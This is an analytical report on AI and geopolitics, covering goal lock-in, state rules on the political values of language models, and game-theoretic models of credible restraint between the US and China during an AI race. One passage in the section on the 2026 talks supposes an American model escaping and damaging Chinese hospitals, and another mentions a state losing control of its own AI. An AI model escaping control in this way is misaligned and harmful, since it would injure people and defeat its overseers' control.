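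Redundancy makes such long periods plausible. Suppose an institution stores several copies of a set of goals and periodically compares them, replacing the rest with the majority version. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of failure of about one in ten million. No government of people could plausibly achieve that, but a system with many independent copies easily could.

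Voting removes only errors that differ between copies. If the designers misunderstood the goals they were trying to specify, every copy would contain and preserve the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues assume that people will learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue intended goals, but the methods for doing so are still imperfect in 2026. They also assume that the institution would face no serious military or economic rivals, either because it had defeated them or because the great powers had set it up together. Under competition, an institution that refused to adapt might lose to one that adapted.

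Leaders might also choose not to fix the state's goals permanently, because rulers usually like to keep their options open and would be unable to revise the goals later. A ruling group might never agree on which goals to fix. But a ruler anxious about regime security might worry more about what successors would change than about being unable to change course, as might a party that had watched Deng dismantle Mao's policies. Fixed goals could also matter without lasting forever, since a system that preserved one government's aims for 300 years would outlast any present plan to wait for better leaders.

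Lock-in would therefore give unusual weight to whatever the decision-makers happened to want at one moment. For example, if China had locked in its goals in 1966, it might still be trying to spread revolution.

### AI models as carriers of a state's values

Governments already regulate the values that AI models express. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check their models. The models must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those they should.

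In July 2025 Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order applies only to what the government buys, so a company can still sell a different model to the public. The Chinese rule covers nearly every AI service offered to the public and protects the ruling party from criticism. The American order is still political, because someone in government has to decide which answers count as neutral.

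Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models for *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

A model's general political outlook is harder to measure than its refusals, which are fairly easy to count. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The results varied with the language of the question and the model's origin, and Western models differed from one another. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that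 a model may give one opinion when forced to choose from a list and another when writing its own answer. A single score for a model's politics is therefore not very reliable.

These differences can affect users. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. The experiment measured views right after one short task, so it cannot show how long the change lasted or what years of use would do.

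A school in Kenya might choose a Chinese model because it is free to download and runs on cheap hardware. Its pupils could get evasive answers about Tiananmen Square, although nobody in Beijing had planned to influence them. Another school might choose an American model and get American assumptions about free speech or religion. If millions of people rely on a model for advice, its makers' values can spread much further than any government intended.

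The spread is easier to reverse than conquest. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had previously avoided, and released the result for anyone to use. Most schools could not do this, but they could switch to another model, at least while several were available. After one state had gained a decisive advantage, there might be only one supplier, and its government could then deliberately change what the model teaches, where its influence had previously been accidental.

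## Whether a state can prove it will show restraint

If a state expected to win the AI race but had no wish to destroy its rivals, they could not see its intentions, and fearing the worst, they might start a preventive war while they could still hurt it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals such as China. The United States might itself gain by giving up the option of threatening its rivals' survival, because a war with a nuclear power would be disastrous even for a country likely to win it.

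Promising restraint is the simplest way to reassure a rival, but a promise alone is cheap talk, a statement that an aggressive government would also make because it gives up nothing by doing so. A rival would learn more from a costly signal, an act that conveys a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. To look for such an act, Patell and Guest adapt a game that the political scientist James Fearon devised to study threats.

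### The game

The players are a leading state, which is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival. They move in this order:

1. Chance makes the leading state restrained or aggressive. It knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability of each. The leading state then chooses a signal of size m, which can be zero.
2. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or waits.
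3. If the rival waited, the leading state gains its advantage and either dominates the rival or holds back.

Peace is worth zero to both states. In a war, each loses c. If the leading state dominates its rival, the rival loses V_B, which is greater than c. An aggressive leading state gains V_D from domination, while a restrained one gains nothing. Patell and Guest solve several versions of the game, and the meaning of m varies between them. In the table, m is a penalty that the leading state incurs only if it promises restraint and then breaks the promise. The illustrative values are c = 10, V_B = 50 and V_D = 100.

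| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The leading state dominates the rival | −m | 100 − m | −50 |
| The leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival would rather fight than be dominated, but would much rather have peace.

### Why paying in advance reveals nothing

Suppose that m is instead a payment the leading state makes at the start and never gets back, such as the money wasted on a cancelled weapons project. If paying prevents a war, a restrained state ends up with −m instead of −10, so it will pay up to 10. An aggressive state ends up with 100 − m instead of −10, so it will pay up to 110. In general, the limits are c for the restrained state and V_D + c for the aggressive one. An aggressive state will make any payment that a restrained state would make, so the two types cannot separate,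 that is, reveal themselves by acting differently. A payment between 10 and 110 would make sense only for an aggressive state, so heavy spending on reassurance should, if anything, make the rival more suspicious.

Spreading a payment over future years, as with the upkeep of a foreign base, does not help a state prove it will show restraint, because the state owes the same amount however it behaves.

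A state can make a threat believable by wasting money, because a state determined to defend an ally has more to gain from convincing others than a bluffing state does, and so will spend more. This doesn't work for promises of restraint, because the state that plans to attack gains the most from being believed. The same problem limits Kydd's more hopeful result about friendly gestures, since a coming decisive advantage gives a greedy state more to gain from being trusted.

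### How a penalty removes the temptation

A penalty m for breaking the promise instead changes what an aggressive state does once it has the advantage. The state can dominate the rival and receive 100 − m, or hold back and receive zero, so it holds back if m is at least 100, or in general at least V_D. Both types then make the promise and keep it, which game theorists call pooling. The rival learns nothing about the leading state's type, but it can safely wait because either type would hold back.

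A penalty of 60 would not be enough, because an aggressive state that made the promise and broke it would still have a net gain of 40. The promise would therefore make its rival no safer.

A deposit that the leading state gets back only if it shows restraint, which Patell and Guest call a reducible cost, must also be worth at least V_D to prevent domination.

Breaking a promise usually damages a state's reputation, but that penalty would probably be too small to deter a state with a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their deals. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling as a hated tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but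 they doubt it would be enough by itself.

Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state certain of winning could still lose a lot by dominating its rivals. Fighting China could divert resources from an economic boom and end profitable trade, and a few surviving warheads could threaten American cities. Such losses reduce V_D, and therefore the penalty needed to back the promise.

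Aschenbrenner's proposed deal does badly on this test because the United States would make its promise only once its victory was assured, when other countries would have the least power to punish it for breaking that promise. China would also not yet have heard the offer when it had to decide whether to attack.

### A special case in which the types separate

Patell and Guest find one situation in which a penalty reveals the leading state's type. Suppose an aggressive state expects a loss of r if it leaves its advantage unused, because it fears the rival might later build its own powerful AI. If it promises restraint, it gets −r by keeping the promise or V_D − m by breaking it. If neither is better than −c, its payoff from fighting at once, it refuses to promise. A restrained state makes the promise because it does not have this fear. The types therefore separate if r is at least c and m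 is at least V_D + c.

For example, if r = 15 and m = 120, an aggressive state that promised restraint would lose 15 by keeping its promise or 20 by breaking it. It would lose only 10 in an immediate war, so it refuses to make the promise. The rival infers from this refusal that the state is aggressive, and attacks.

If r were only 5, the same aggressive state would make the promise and keep it, because the penalty of 120 is more than enough to deter it. Separation gives the rival better information, but it produces a war that pooling would have avoided. Separation also happens only if an aggressive state would rather be attacked now than live with an advantage it cannot use. Up-front payments do not separate the types even in this case.

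### How much doubt a rival can live with

A rival can choose to wait without being certain that the leading state will show restraint. Suppose p is the chance that waiting leads to domination, V_B is the rival's loss if it is dominated, and c is its loss from war. The rival's average loss from waiting is pV_B, so it should wait as long as p ≤ c/V_B. With c = 10 and V_B = 50, it should wait if the chance of domination is at most 0.2.

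Real governments have several reasons to think a rival is fairly unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from AI and abuse it. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will gain it if it is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States will abuse it after gaining it. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of abuse, so China waits.

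But if China became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the chance would rise to 0.4. China would then attack unless something halved its estimate of how likely the United States was to abuse the advantage. Promises of restraint would matter most then, but they would also be hardest to believe.

The threshold also depends on the kind of attack the rival is considering. If the rival would lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack on data centres, the attack would be worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent. A government that would never start a war over a 6 per cent risk might therefore still try sabotage.

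Attacks can also fail, a possibility the game leaves out. If an attack has only a 0.5 chance of stopping the leading state, and failure leaves the danger unchanged, the threshold for war doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But the Cuban missile crisis showed that leaders will run some risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

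Katzke and Futerman are more worried. They argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can win themselves. A project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the state cannot be sure of winning.

### When the leading state changes its mind

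Governments change their aims, as the previous section described, so a promise of restraint also has to hold if the state that made it becomes aggressive. In Appendix F, Patell and Guest assume that a restrained state becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. They conclude that the penalty arrangement can break down if p exceeds c/V_B.

One step in this argument needs correcting. The arrangement works because the penalty m is at least V_D, which is enough to deter an aggressive state. If an aggressive government of that kind replaces a restrained one, it faces the same penalty and also holds back. A change of type is dangerous only if the new government's gain from domination exceeds m. Patell and Guest also assume that, without such changes, a rival that saw the state's signal would be sure the state was restrained. Under pooling the rival could not be sure, because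 aggressive states send that signal too.

Their threshold is still correct if p is the chance that, when the state has to choose, its gain from domination will exceed the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 120 and there is a 30 per cent chance of an aggressive government being in office. Nine in ten such governments would gain 100 from domination and one in ten would gain 300. Only those that would gain 300 have a reason to accept the penalty, so the chance of domination is 3 per cent rather than 30.

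This makes restraint look more achievable, but only if the penalty keeps its value. Patell and Guest warn elsewhere that the advantage itself might reduce the penalty. If the United States became so strong that other countries could impose only half of the planned penalty, it would fall from 120 to 60, and every aggressive government would be dangerous again.

A promise does not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up in AI or to negotiate a safer arrangement. If the promise has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it will have failed is about 19 per cent after seven years and 22 per cent after eight. A rival willing to accept a 20 per cent chance of failure could therefore rely on it for seven years.

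### Measures that might make a promise believable

The proposed measures either raise the penalty for domination or try to make domination impossible.

AI developers write model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. In the most ambitious version of their proposal, every American model would refuse to help threaten a rival's survival or build a successor model without the same rule.

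Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse to plan attacks, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply retrain it to drop a refusal. China would have to confirm that every model it knew about followed a rule against planning attacks, and that no secret data centre held one that did not. A model that followed the rule might still design better motors and sensors, which the armed forces could put into drones. If developers made the rule permanent, they could not correct any mistakes in it.

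Laws could make it harder for a president to get around such rules. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require consultation before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation, and close some exceptions to the rules for reporting covert action. These laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack carried out by machines in an afternoon would meet neither condition.

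**Chips held abroad.** Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep a large number of American AI chips abroad as a deposit, in a place it does not control, while Americans go on using them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They would stay abroad indefinitely, because an aggressive government could wait for a fixed return date and then attack.

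The deposit would have to be worth at least V_D to a country that AI might have made far richer. If automated factories could replace the chips in three months, losing the chips would hardly matter. The United States might also take them back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. A small host country might not dare to destroy American property after watching the United States overwhelm China, because doing so would risk its own survival. China would be more willing to destroy the chips if it were the host, but it could then gain them by starting a war.

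American policy is moving the other way. In November 2026 Trump said the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal and China knew that the United States had no hidden stock of ordinary weapons. The sensors that detect an attack would also have to be impossible for either country to fool, because the United States might want to fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and China might want to hide a real one to keep them locked.

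A limit on where a weapon works would be simpler than one that depends on who started the war. A missile could shut itself down on entering Chinese airspace, and would only have to track its own position to do so. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, so locking a weapon is feasible, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

Even a purely defensive weapon can help an attacker. An interceptor that shoots down only incoming warheads would satisfy Drexler's rule. But a country that also kept a few hundred ordinary missiles could fire them and then use its interceptors to defend against retaliation. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, largely because of this danger.

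**Automatic penalties.** A device could cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike, so the punishment would not depend on a host having the courage to order it. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. Enforcement still depended on governments, however, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

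A physical switch would avoid that problem but create others. China could turn off American defences by forging evidence of an American strike, then attack. The United States could build data centres without the switch, or win the war before the power cut had much effect.

Patell and Guest present the chips, shields and switches as speculative, and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They hope, more practically, that several weak measures could together keep a doubtful rival below its threshold for attacking. If China put the chance of an American decisive advantage at 0.6 and the chance of abuse at 0.4, the combined chance would be 0.24, and it would attack. If the measures lowered the chance of abuse to 0.3, the combined chance would be 0.18, and it would wait. But a measure can backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons might convince China that such weapons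 were close, which would raise its estimate of the chance of an American advantage above 0.6.

### Alternatives to restraint

The leading state could keep capabilities balanced, so that it doesn't get far enough ahead to need a promise of restraint. It might share some of its technology, or both states might install hardware that limits what their AI chips can do. Patell and Guest report that such hardware could take several years to develop. Balance makes it less likely that anyone gains a decisive advantage, so the rival has less need to trust the leading state's intentions.

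The leading state would have to give up something valuable, though, and neither country could easily tell whether they were evenly matched. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are often wrong. If small leads can grow quickly, two nearly equal countries might also be very nervous, because either could win with a brief burst of effort.

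Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains rival states, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect others to disable its project. Rivals could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, launch open cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb its data centres. Burying a data centre for protection could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

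The main attraction of deterrence by sabotage is that it does not require anybody to trust a promise, but the leading state must stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, to build them away from cities and to make clear how they would respond to each step. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

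Delaney estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

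AI development has no obvious red line, so the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving China a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that uncertainty can deter too, and that a small cyberattack could show where China's limits are before anyone used missiles. But the United States would have to interpret that attack correctly during a crisis, and governments have often misread less alarming behaviour.

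Sabotage also makes preventive action easier to choose, as the threshold of 0.04 showed. Frequent small attacks could delay superintelligence but make both governments more hostile by the time one of them built it.

**Not building superintelligence.** Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build it. Most people who think such an agreement is hopeless treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each state most wants both to hold back and races only because it expects the other to. These illustrative payoffs fit their description:

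| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a state gets 4 if both states hold back, 3 if only it races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only it holds back. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. A state should hold back if q is at least two-thirds. Inspections could raise q above that level.

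If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of q, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value below 4 because even the winner would risk a war, losing control of its own AI, or ending up with a tyrant at home. A government that ignored those dangers, or whose leader wanted to be the tyrant, would put it higher. So their proposal also depends partly on intentions, although the states would have to trust each other before either has overwhelming power, while both can still punish cheating.

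They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI and would be separate from the wider economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is in December 2026, when companies use similar chips to serve customers and to train their most advanced models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore provide only a temporary solution.

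Of these alternatives, verified limits seem the most promising where inspection is feasible, because fewer governments would be frightened and need reassurance. Measures of restraint would still be useful in case the limits failed.

### Trusting wrongly and fearing wrongly

A rival that waits and is then dominated loses 50, which is 40 more than it would have lost in a war. If it attacks a state that would have left it alone, it loses 10 unnecessarily. Wrongly trusting the state is therefore four times as bad for the rival as wrongly attacking it, so the rival attacks once the chance of domination exceeds one in five.

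If the rival attacks a leading state that would have shown restraint, that state also loses 10, which the rival ignores. Someone who cared equally about both countries' losses would compare 20 with 50 and wait until the chance that the leading state would not show restraint exceeded 0.4. If that chance were between 0.2 and 0.4, a selfish rival would start a war that such a person would oppose.

The numbers also depend on whose losses they represent. Rulers who expect an American victory to remove them might put the loss from domination at 50 and the loss from war at 10. Their citizens, who would suffer most of the deaths in a war, might put war at 40 and domination, meaning life under a government obedient to Washington, at 30. No probability of domination would then justify an attack for those citizens. Patell and Guest assume that domination is always worse than war, which is more likely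 to be true for the Chinese Communist Party than for the Chinese people.

The leading state could therefore reduce the danger by making its victory less bad for the other side's rulers. A believable promise to leave the Party in power, even while demanding that China disarm, might cut V_B from 50 to 25 and double the threshold to 0.4. But this promise would disappoint anyone who wanted the United States to win to spread democracy.

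In 1963 officials in John F. Kennedy's government considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, an episode that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for preventive action. The officials feared what Mao might do with a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about stopping him. They did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Mao received Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972. Waiting was the better choice, but the United States could still defend itself because the bomb did not give China a decisive advantage. A government facing a rival's decisive advantage from AI could not count on being able to defend itself if it waited.

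An attack can also create the hostility it was meant to prevent. A restrained state that survived a preventive strike would have a new reason to disarm its attacker, and its voters would probably elect leaders who wanted to do so.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI at least twice, so their talks are a small test of what unwritten assurances can convey.

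After their summit in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese governments both spoke of "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it. Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. When news came in July that the two governments would hold talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators took the offer to talk as a sign of American weakness rather than restraint. Asia Times reported that they said the Americans wanted the talks because they feared losing their lead, and that they expected more American restrictions.

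At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on military communication during a crisis. These steps could prevent an accidental war. For example, if an American model escaped and damaged Chinese hospitals, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But a restrained government and an aggressive one would both want to avoid such a war, so agreeing to a hotline is almost no evidence of which kind a government is.

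Trump's other remarks were less reassuring. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led by at least a year. He also said he was not looking to share the technology. A Chinese official who believed him would have thought the United States more likely to gain a decisive advantage, and would have had no new reason to think it less likely to abuse one.

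Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* reports that China's official news agency said only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, which is a broader aim but a weaker commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details.

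An agreement to keep AI under human control would address the fear that AI might start a war by itself, but even if it were detailed and perfectly kept, it would not commit a state to restraint. A president or general secretary could still use AI to win a war or destroy another country's government, and an aggressive leader would be especially keen to keep control of the machines that could do it.

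The leaders could agree on a written statement when they wanted to. In Shenzhen they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*. Like that declaration, a written sentence about AI would not have bound either side, but it would have recorded what each had promised and made a later breach easier to identify. The same article quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. He is probably close to right, but his view doesn't explain what the United States wants the lead for.

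Actions around the summit were more informative than the assurances. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip technology only days before. That shows Washington wants to stay ahead, but a government would want that whether it was frightened or ambitious. Neither country admitted inspectors, put anything valuable at risk or accepted a penalty for breaking its word.

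The clearest assurance in Shenzhen was Trump's personal one to Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump has about two years left in office, and Xi is 73.
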